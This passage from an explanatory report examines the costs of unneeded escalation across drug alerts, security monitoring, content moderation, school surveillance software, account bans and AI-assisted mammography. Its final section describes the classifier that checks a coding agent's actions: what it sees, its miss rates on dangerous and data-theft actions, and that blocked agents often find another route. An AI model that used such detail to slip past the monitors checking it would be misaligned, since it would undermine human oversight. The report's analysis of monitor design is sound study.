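- The doctor knows something that the software doesn't, for example that the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble.
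- The doctor prescribes the drug anyway but, because of the warning, orders an extra blood test.
- The doctor is tired of warnings and dismisses one that mattered. Ancker and colleagues note that overrides have been linked to serious harm, including deaths.

Only the first is evidence that the alert was unneeded, and even then the software may have lacked the information to avoid it. The override rate also doesn't measure the value of an accepted alert. If one error is as bad as 50 reviews, warnings are worthwhile even when doctors override nine in ten, provided the tenth prevents an error.

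A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The share of alerts that pharmacists accepted doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this could have happened without anyone paying more attention. If pharmacists accept 7 alerts in 100 and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they now accept 7 in 50, which is 14%. To show that attention improved, the hospital would have to compare responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the change.

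Reviewers' own reports of fatigue aren't conclusive evidence of how the load affects them either. In the hospital interviews, some clinicians reported less fatigue from alerts they found useless, because they had stopped relying on those alerts.

### One analyst's 99%

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Their analysts spend much of the day deciding whether an alarm matters. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven such centres, five of them in Britain. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed.

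The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and other people's experience varied. One survey respondent reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200. Alahmadi and colleagues also found that most of the alerts analysts called false positives were "benign triggers", one analyst's term for alerts in which the software correctly detects a pattern that has an innocent cause.

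One of the customers, for example, sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Those words are also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The rule worked as designed, and the analysts couldn't turn it off without missing real attacks of that kind. Preventing these false alarms would have required giving the software information about what the shop sold, not a more accurate detector of the phrase.

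Human reviewers also escalated cases unnecessarily. Analysts who monitored other companies' networks told the interviewers that they sent customers many doubtful alarms because they feared looking incompetent if they kept quiet. Like banks that over-report, they faced more blame for missing a problem than for raising a false alarm.

Studies disagree about whether false positives are a serious problem in this work. Kokulu and colleagues, whose earlier interviews prompted the questions that Alahmadi and colleagues at Oxford asked, found that analysts did not consider them a major issue. The disagreement may be partly about words, since an analyst who calls some false alarms "noise" will report fewer false positives. Neither study used a random sample, and Alahmadi and colleagues reached their participants through senior managers.

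Logs give a better idea of alert volume. Yang (2024) analysed 115 million alerts that an American supercomputing centre logged between 2018 and 2022, or about 23 million a year. The centre had 227 reports of true attacks from 2002 to 2022, about 11 a year. The two averages cover different periods, and the counts don't show how many of the alerts a person looked at.

Little is known about how well analysts judge alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from their own systems. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. Analysts may be recognising familiar alarms without working through the evidence, which is quick and usually right but risky when an attack resembles a false alarm. The experiment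 did not vary the number of alarms, so it did not test whether a heavier load would have made the employees less accurate.

Alahmadi and colleagues describe how, in 2013, new detection software at the retailer Target flagged malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm. This is a plausible case of alert fatigue, but one incident can't show that the team would have believed a system that raised fewer alarms.

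### Distress among content moderators

Content moderators face a different burden because some of what they review is horrifying. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. They measured distress with the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about the previous week, scored from 0 to 40. A score of 13 or more is associated with depression. The table compares their results with those of an earlier anonymous online survey by the same group.

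| | Earlier survey | One company, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| CORE-10 score of 13 or more | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

The high response rate makes the 2025 figures more trustworthy for that company, because the earlier survey may have attracted people the job had hurt. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly.

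Neither survey had a control group. The company's moderators averaged 10.7 on the CORE-10, against 4.7 in a separate study of the general population, but the two groups differ in more than their jobs. Most of the moderators were men, most lived in Asia, and their average age was about 30. Comparing them with the company's other staff would be fairer, but the survey provides only limited evidence for that. About half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said that their wellbeing had improved.

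A study that followed moderators over time is more reassuring, though it comes from their employer. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) tracked 311 people at the outsourcing company TaskUs, all with access to its resilience training. On a scale from 10 to 50, secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from other people's suffering) averaged 21.1 in the first three months of employment, 21.5 at five to ten months and 21.2 at 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0, still in the scale's low range.

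Only 131 of the 311 supplied data for the third period. Some of the others had left, some had joined too late, and some may not have answered. Those 131 had started with an average stress score of 20.2, and the paper's figures imply that the other 180 had started at about 21.8. The third average may therefore be lower partly because more stressed people were missing from it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the training helped. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological resilience, so the study can't show how less carefully chosen moderators would have fared.

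None of this research isolates the effect of unneeded reviews. Spence and DeMarco asked how often moderators saw distressing content, not how many harmless posts they reviewed, and Savio and colleagues recorded neither. The distinction matters because lowering the imaginary platform's threshold would multiply reviews by 3.6 but expose moderators to only 8% more harmful items. That would add little distress if distress comes from harmful content, but could add a great deal if it comes from monotony and time pressure. Some harmless items are upsetting too, such as news footage of a massacre, so a count of harmful items would be an imperfect measure of exposure to distressing content.

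### Has more escalation ever caught less?

None of these studies lowered a working system's escalation threshold and compared how many harmful cases reviewers found before and after. The evidence therefore supports the reversal only indirectly, as a possibility that no one has observed on a review queue.

In a chart review by Miller, Boro and colleagues (2011), which Ancker and colleagues describe, experts judged which overrides of drug-interaction alerts had been inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that had arrived at the same time. This finding links unimportant alerts to worse decisions about important ones, but does not show whether the extra alerts caught enough other problems to compensate.

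A rough calculation from the New York reminders suggests that one more reminder per visit would reduce the number the median clinician acts on by 8%. She received 3.2 reminders per visit. If she accepted 20% of them, she would act on 0.64 per visit. With one more reminder and a 30% lower chance of accepting each, she would act on 14% of 4.2, or 0.59. Because the 30% figure is statistically uncertain, the change could be anything from a 21% decrease to an 8% increase. The calculation also assumes that the extra reminders caused the fall in acceptance. Acting on fewer reminders doesn't necessarily mean missing more that mattered, since she may have skipped the trivial ones.

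The mammogram results can also be applied to the imaginary platform. As the odds of cancer fell from 1:1 to 1:99, the miss rate rose by 18 percentage points, an average of about 2.7 points each time the odds halved. Nobody has shown that the rise is this even, but if it is, lowering the platform's threshold would cut recognition from 95% to about 90%, because the queue would go from 5.5 harmless items for each harmful one to about 20. A 90% recognition rate is just above break-even, so the moderators would find only 18 more harmful items, with 830 extra reviews for each.

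Escalating everything would be worse. The share of harmful items that moderators recognize would fall to about 84%, below the 85.5% needed to break even, so they would do 94,150 more reviews and find about 18 fewer harmful items. The platform would see only that its moderators were confirming less harm than before, and might mistake that for a drop in harmful content.

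## What does an unneeded escalation cost the person flagged?

A moderator on the imaginary platform spends about three minutes on each of the 4,950 harmless items and usually dismisses it. If the item was a public post, the review hardly affects its author. If it was a private message or a family photograph, a stranger has now seen it. If the moderators wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless items, about 248 people will face something worse, such as losing access to an account, having to answer questions, a police visit, or a record that outlasts the mistake.

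### What school monitoring software flags

School monitoring is one of the better-documented cases, partly because reporters can request records from public schools. The American company Gaggle scans what students write and upload on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. About 1,500 school districts use it to monitor some 6 million students, according to Fortune (2025).

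In the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) analysed Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence, Kansas. The software alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. Adults therefore examined students' work or messages on nearly 800 occasions and found nothing to act on, even though the software's precision, just over a third, was more than twice the imaginary platform's.

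Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' school accounts. The principal's office called the students in, and those who had copies on their own devices could show that the alarm was false. A student without a copy would have had more trouble proving it. In an account in the AI Incident Database, one student says security guards took her out of class for questioning. She later worked out that the flagged picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops.

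Monitoring can also expose private material to people outside the school. Schools in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave almost 3,500 unredacted student documents to reporters who had requested records about the software. The documents had no password protection, according to New West Record. Such a release could harm students whether or not the alert was justified.

Software that looks for AI-written homework also leads to students being questioned. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) collected Reddit posts in which students described false accusations. One student had to explain how AI detectors work to several teachers and school board members, after a teacher asked ChatGPT whether it had written the student's essay and got the answer yes. Others had not been accused but feared bad grades. Anonymous posts can't show how often this happens,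 but they suggest that false alarms also worry students who haven't been flagged.

The harm is much greater when police get involved. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee wrote in a chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in jail without being able to speak to her parents. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation.

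An adult could reasonably have wanted to read that conversation, but the arrest is much harder to justify. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school should have treated the message as "a teachable moment". However, Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so the school had little discretion.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric evaluation, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, but the figures don't show how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such an evaluation as traumatic.

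### The case for monitoring

Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) lists 26,855 emergency calls to schools in the 2024–25 school year, 455,348 less urgent alerts and 1,088 lives that the company says it helped save. Nobody can check the number of lives saved, because nobody can observe what those students would have done without the alert. If the company's figure were right, there would be about 443 calls and alerts for each life, and most parents would accept a lot of unneeded reading at that rate.

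The school district in Neosho, Missouri, averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian Beacon, a competing product. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that the district has since had none for four years, which the vendor credits to its efforts. The software may have helped, but districts are more likely to buy such a tool after an unusually bad period, and a company with many customers can choose which one to talk about.

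The preprint *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares 65 counties that used Beacon continuously with 1,236 others. Their youth suicide rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The preprint adjusts for demographics and region but, by its own account, can't establish much about cause. For example, counties that kept paying for monitoring may also have hired more counsellors.

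Earlier in 2025, Newsday reported that no independent study had shown a measurable reduction in suicide or violence from such tools, and that the research organisation RAND had found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux pointed out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten said they used AI to flag students' activity, but only six said they had a team of people to review the flags. Twelve monitored students around the clock, and two said their own staff might respond to a crisis, including by contacting the police at their discretion. The study is independent, but it relies on what the companies advertise, so it can't show how accurate their alerts are.

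Students in Lawrence have sued their district, alleging that the monitoring amounts to searching them without suspicion. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that a federal judge dismissed the claims of students who had graduated but let the constitutional claims against the district continue. By then the district had replaced Gaggle with a similar product, but the judge did not consider that enough to end the case.

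### A father's photographs

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) describes a San Francisco father, whom it calls Mark, who photographed his son's swollen genitals in February 2021 to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics, which worked.

Mark's phone had backed up the photographs to Google, where a classifier designed to find new abuse images flagged them. A human moderator then agreed with the classifier, according to a later Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the pictures.

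He lost his emails, contacts and the photographs of his son's first years. His phone service was also with Google, so he lost his number, and without the number or the email address he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. Google also reported him, and within a week of his taking the flagged photographs the police had a warrant for his searches, messages, location history and files. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says that Google employees also looked through his whole collection of family photographs.

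The police investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to tell Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that arrived in December, about ten months after it began. He appealed to Google a second time and enclosed the police report. Google refused again and later told him it was permanently deleting the account.

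A father in Houston went through nearly the same thing that month, after a paediatrician asked for photographs. He showed a detective his messages with the doctor, and the police quickly cleared him. The Times reporter has since said that neither father recovered his account, though one got back some data that Google had given to the police.

Google stands by both decisions. It told the Times that its reviewers saw no rash or redness in Mark's photographs and found another video they considered problematic, which showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember the video and no longer had access to it, but he thought it probably showed a family moment one morning. A company may also ban material that isn't criminal.

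The reporter, who saw the photographs, called the decision to flag them understandable. They were explicit, and a moderator couldn't tell from the pictures alone that a nurse had requested them. The first escalation may have been justified given the information available then. By the second appeal, though, Google had an explanation and the result of a police investigation, so it could no longer blame missing context.

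### The alert that reviewers had already cancelled

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

| Time | What happened |
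|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three safety officials, one of them from the county police, review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers had therefore cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal called. Allen told WMAR, a local television station, that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

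The Baltimore Banner describes the findings of an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them at the police department. The principal opened the video from a text message, enlarged the image and didn't notice the cancellation until after the police had cleared the grounds. Staff outside the review team received alerts only for their information, but nothing stopped them from acting on one.

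Fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023 had required the police. Human reviewers make such an imprecise system tolerable, and anyone who acts on an alert without waiting for them is very likely to send officers to an innocent person.

Fox News reported that the schools superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do". The software did request a human check, which gave the right answer, but a school that buys such a system is also responsible for what its staff do with the alerts. The district has since retrained its administrators. Allen's grandfather says Allen is in therapy and avoids the benches where he was sitting.

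### Who gets flagged more often?

Allen is Black, and his family asked whether that was why the software flagged him. The inspector general said that Omnilert "did not show any bias", since it analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race or gender. But software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if its training images included fewer people with dark skin. The district could check for this by using the thousands of alerts it already has to compare how often each group's harmless behaviour sets one off. Allen's grandfather also wondered whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which a test of the software couldn't answer.

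O'Daffer and colleagues say school monitoring could have higher false-alarm rates for Black students, out LGBTQ+ students and lead to excessive discipline of disabled students, but they didn't measure these possible harms. EFF, in its criticism of Gaggle and GoGuardian, claims that such software often disproportionately flags disadvantaged, minority and LGBTQ students. Testing that claim requires a separate false-escalation rate for each group, because an overall rate can hide large differences between groups.

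Suppose a tenth of the imaginary platform's items come from people writing in their second language, and that harm is equally rare among them.

| | Harmless items | False-escalation rate | Unneeded escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | 9,900 | 14% | 1,386 |
| Everyone else | 89,100 | 4% | 3,564 |
| All | 99,000 | 5% | 4,950 |

The platform's totals are the same as before, but second-language writers now receive 28% of the unneeded escalations while writing 10% of the items.

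People who are monitored more are more likely to be wrongly flagged, even when the false-alarm rate per item is the same for everyone. O'Daffer and colleagues suggest that students who have only a school-issued device are more heavily monitored. If software wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a student who writes 500 monitored messages a year has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. A student who does everything on a school laptop and writes 5,000 has a 39% chance. To detect this difference, auditors would have to count false alarms per student as well as per message.

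### What evaluations count, and what appeals could add

Most measures of over-escalation count each unneeded escalation once, whether a moderator glanced at a post or a man permanently lost his email account. Some counts record the mistake as a success. A tally of Omnilert's reviews would list the Kenwood alert as one that officials correctly cancelled within two minutes. The sons of the two fathers Google reported were among the "over 4,260 potential new child victims" that the CyberTipline said it had brought to the authorities' attention in 2021.

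The next table sets the figures available from these cases beside the ones needed to estimate what false alarms cost.

| Cost | Available figure | Figure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Nearly two-thirds of Lawrence's alerts were nonissues | How many people read each one, and how long the material was kept |
| Frozen account | Google disabled over 270,000 accounts in 2021 over abuse material | Accounts disabled by mistake, and days until each was restored |
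| Questioning | Individual students' accounts | Students questioned over alerts that staff later dismissed |
| Police contact | 72 hospitalisations in Polk County | Visits, searches, arrests and hospitalisations that proved unneeded |
| Lasting record | Individual cases | Files kept after the police or school had cleared someone |

Schools could collect several of these themselves. RAND recommends that districts track what happens to students after a suicide-risk alert, according to K-12 Dive. Getting the results published may be harder. Lurye found that vendors closely guard their false-alarm rates. The Lawrence Journal-World reports that a judge ordered the Lawrence district to pay $113,000 in legal fees and costs after it broke the state's open records law in handling requests about its monitoring software.

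Appeals are another source of evidence, but they miss many errors. Suppose the imaginary platform's moderators confirm 855 harmful items and 248 harmless ones, and the platform suspends one user for each item. If a fifth of the 248 innocent users appeal and the platform restores half of those accounts, it will reverse about 25 suspensions. It could then report that it had corrected 2.3% of its suspensions, even though 22% were wrong.

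Some people cannot appeal. Puertas (2024) describes a disabled TikTok creator who recovered her banned account the day after a press interview, but found that the platform had removed nearly 500 of her more than 600 videos and offered no way to contest the removals. Others may stay silent because of what they were accused of. Jon Callas of the EFF thought that most people wrongly flagged for child abuse would not want to publicise it.

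A company can also reject a valid appeal. If Google judged its accuracy by its own appeal decisions, both fathers would count as correct detections. A Colorado mother whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked would also have counted as one at first. Google refused to reconsider her case, then restored her account four months after disabling it, after the Times asked about it. Appeal figures would be more informative if companies also reported how often the police cleared flagged users and what the company did next.

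Asking people at the time whether a flag is correct is a way to measure false alarms without relying on appeals. Alongside, a wellbeing app for schools, scans what students type for signs of danger. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* explains that when the app detects a possible risk, it asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student says no, a member of the clinical team reviews the chat within 24 hours. A student in real danger may deny it, so the answers alone would overstate false alarms. The clinicians' verdicts on those denials would give a better estimate, which would include students who would never have complained.

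## What reduces unneeded escalation without missing more?

Any team can cut unneeded reviews by raising the escalation threshold, so a shorter queue doesn't prove that a remedy works. The table compares two changes to the imaginary platform. In the first, engineers raise the threshold until the software escalates 80% of harmful items and 2% of harmless ones. In the second, they give the classifier better information, such as the conversation a post replies to, and it escalates 92% of harmful items and the same 2% of harmless ones.

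| | Present threshold | Higher threshold | Better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 5,850 | 2,780 | 2,900 |
| Unneeded reviews | 4,950 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Missed harmful items | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 28.8% | 31.7% |

Raising the threshold and providing better information each remove 2,970 unneeded reviews and roughly double the precision. A team that tracked only its queue could hardly tell the two changes apart, but the higher threshold doubles the misses, while better information reduces them. The higher threshold may still be worthwhile, since it saves about 31 reviews for each additional miss. Fine-tuning a model to weigh unneeded reviews against misses sets a better threshold, but doesn't help the model tell harmful cases from harmless ones. To reduce both errors, a team has to change the information the software uses or which reviewer sees which case, and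 it can show that both fell only if someone counted the misses.

### A second reader for the riskiest mammograms

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, although most women screened don't have cancer. The second reading is a form of escalation. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could choose which mammograms needed a second reading.

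Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms in the highest risk band, and one read the rest.

Radiologists also used Transpara while reading the mammograms. They could see its score, and in the top three bands they could turn on marks showing suspicious areas after a first look without them. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, they had instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The software never cleared or recalled anyone by itself.

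*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women in the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers all the women in the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) adds interval cancers, the closest measure screening has of missed cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

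| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. Lång and colleagues didn't time the radiologists, but at their assumed rate of 50 mammograms an hour, the 48,444 readings avoided would have taken about 970 hours.

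The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial did not establish a reduction.

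In MASAI, AI removed much unneeded work for radiologists but didn't reduce unneeded recalls. Seven more healthy women were called back in the AI group than in the control group.

### Where the gain came from

The interim results show why the second readings were so easy to cut.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
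| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Under standard practice, every mammogram in all three rows would be read twice, even though the cancer rate is hundreds of times higher in the last row than in the first.

Routing alone can't easily explain why radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings. The marks probably helped them notice small tumours. Lång and colleagues also hoped the prevalence effect would help, because radiologists who knew the score would be more willing to recall women with high-risk mammograms and less willing to recall the others. The trial tested the routing, marks and scores together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A team that copied only the routing might save work without finding more cancers.

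Some of the 76 additional cancers may not have needed finding. Of these, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind would never cause harm. Finding a harmless cancer still counts as a correct escalation and raises the share of cancers found at screening, even if the woman gains nothing from treatment. But the trial found no increase in low-grade in situ tumours, the kind doctors worry most about finding unnecessarily, and the AI group still had a higher share of cancers found at screening when Gommers and colleagues counted only invasive cancers.

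### Why few other queues can copy it

MASAI could count missed cancers because Swedish cancer diagnoses go into a registry, which could be matched against the women screened. Tissue samples confirmed the cancers. A moderation platform has no registry of posts that turned out to be real threats, so it cannot count misses this way.

The reviewers were also unusually good. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. Lång and colleagues say the results depend on these radiologists' performance. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one version of the AI program. The centre already recalled only about 2% of women, so there were few unneeded recalls to remove.

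The population was stable too. Sweden invites the same age groups at regular intervals, and no one alters tumours to get past the software, the way scammers alter their posts.

Programmes that started with more false alarms may have more to gain from AI support. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women screened with AI support, while cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and readers' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 and recalls stayed about the same. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences could have contributed to these results. The detection rates also don't measure how many cancers screening missed.

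### Letting the software decide alone

A bolder approach is to let software close some cases without a human reader. An early example is CoDoC, described by Dvijotham and colleagues in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023), which is trained to choose when to rely on a diagnostic AI model and when to defer to clinicians. On records from a UK breast screening programme, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers.

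CoDoC's developers measured both kinds of error and found that one fell without the other rising. But the clinicians' verdicts in their records came from ordinary practice. Readers may behave differently once software removes the easy cases and leaves a harder queue with a higher proportion of cancers. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, described the research as set in a "hypothetical medical setting". No prospective trial of CoDoC itself seems to have followed.

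A later Dutch study has the same limitation. According to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025), it used more than 41,000 past mammograms from over 15,000 women. The software decided the cases it was certain about and left the rest to radiologists, which cut the workload by 38% with similar recall and detection rates. Verboom, one of the researchers, notes in RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* that AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, and that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. She would ideally like a prospective trial.

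*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective Spanish trial of a related approach that used risk scores instead of learned deferral. The trial applied two strategies in parallel to 31,301 women's mammograms. One was standard double reading. In the other, no radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated low risk. MASAI suggests how much reading this might save. A radiologist there read 30,464 low-scoring mammograms and found six cancers, and those readings were about two thirds of the AI group's total.

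The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the abstract reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer (2026). But it also raised recalls by 14.8%, too much to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the precision of the recalls stayed the same, so the number of healthy women recalled must have risen by about 15% too.

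With tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered picture of the breast, recalls and detection stayed stable while the workload fell by 65.5%, but recalls and detection both rose with ordinary digital mammography. This difference would be worth checking in another trial before a screening programme relied on it.

Applying both strategies to the same women is a good way to count misses because it reveals any cancer that double reading caught and the AI strategy did not. Cancers that both missed appear only in later follow-up.

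### When two models disagree

A system without a reliable risk score can run two models on the same case and escalate when their answers differ. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used this method to fill in a table of facts from published trials of prostate cancer treatments, with 133 columns for each trial. One AI agent reads the whole paper, including page images, while another sees only the text passages its searches retrieve. A third agent settles their differences, and a verifier rereads the cited page. A person reviews the cells where the first two agents disagree and any value the verifier can't reproduce.

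The review queue held 15.6% of the cells and 40% of the errors. Its precision was 27%, so reviewers would check 3.7 cells for each error found. These figures imply that about 10.5% of all cells contained errors, so a reviewer choosing cells at random would check nine or ten for each error.

| Which cells a person reviews | Share of cells | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.70% |
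| A random selection | 15.6% | 93.00% |
| Disagreements and unverified values | 15.6% | 95.22% |
| The same, plus cells both agents left empty | 63.4% | 98.04% |

In a table of 10,000 cells, the first 1,560 reviews would add the equivalent of 352 correct cells, or one for every 4.4 reviews. The last step would take another 4,780 reviews and add 282, or one for every 17. Choosing those 4,780 cells at random from the unreviewed ones would have brought accuracy to about 97.9%, almost as high as choosing them with EviSearch. Once reviewers have dealt with the disagreements, EviSearch is of little help in finding the remaining errors.

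Those remaining errors are a serious weakness of the method. It doesn't flag a mistake that both agents make, and 60% of the errors never reached the queue. The method gives the agents different views of the paper to make their mistakes less alike, but both run on the same model.

Ahuja and colleagues counted misses by having another language model score every cell against values that clinicians had entered. The 95.22% accuracy figure assumes that reviewers correct every error in the queue. If they corrected four in five, accuracy would be about 94.5%, still higher than with perfect review of a random selection.

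Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had language models sort 300 patients' messages into four levels, from self-care to emergency. They found that when two models agreed, their answer was reliable for self-care but not for urgent review by a clinician. A clinic might use agreement to close some self-care messages, but it would need another way to reduce unneeded urgent reviews. Self-care was the right answer for 144 of the messages and urgent review for only 37, so the result might not hold in a queue with a different mix.

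### Replacing permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Like an override rate, an approval rate doesn't prove that the prompts were useless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, so they seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others.

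Auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, replaces most of the prompts with a classifier. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check, since developers can undo the edits. A language model checks most other actions. It is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first stage favors blocking, and a second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first one flags.

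| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data-theft attempts allowed (1,000 invented ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

By the company's own figures, adding the second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. The second stage looks only at actions the first stage flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage allowed. If the classifier had the imaginary platform's mix of cases, adding the second stage would prevent 8,019 unneeded blocks and allow 104 more harmful items, or about 77 unneeded blocks prevented for each additional miss.

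The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which is another example of verification bias.

Auto mode also makes each unneeded block less disruptive. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The user hears about the block only sometimes, and takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Under the cost rule for escalation, a less disruptive check justifies a lower threshold. A team that can't make its software more accurate may still be able to make false alarms less disruptive.

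### Testers against the classifier

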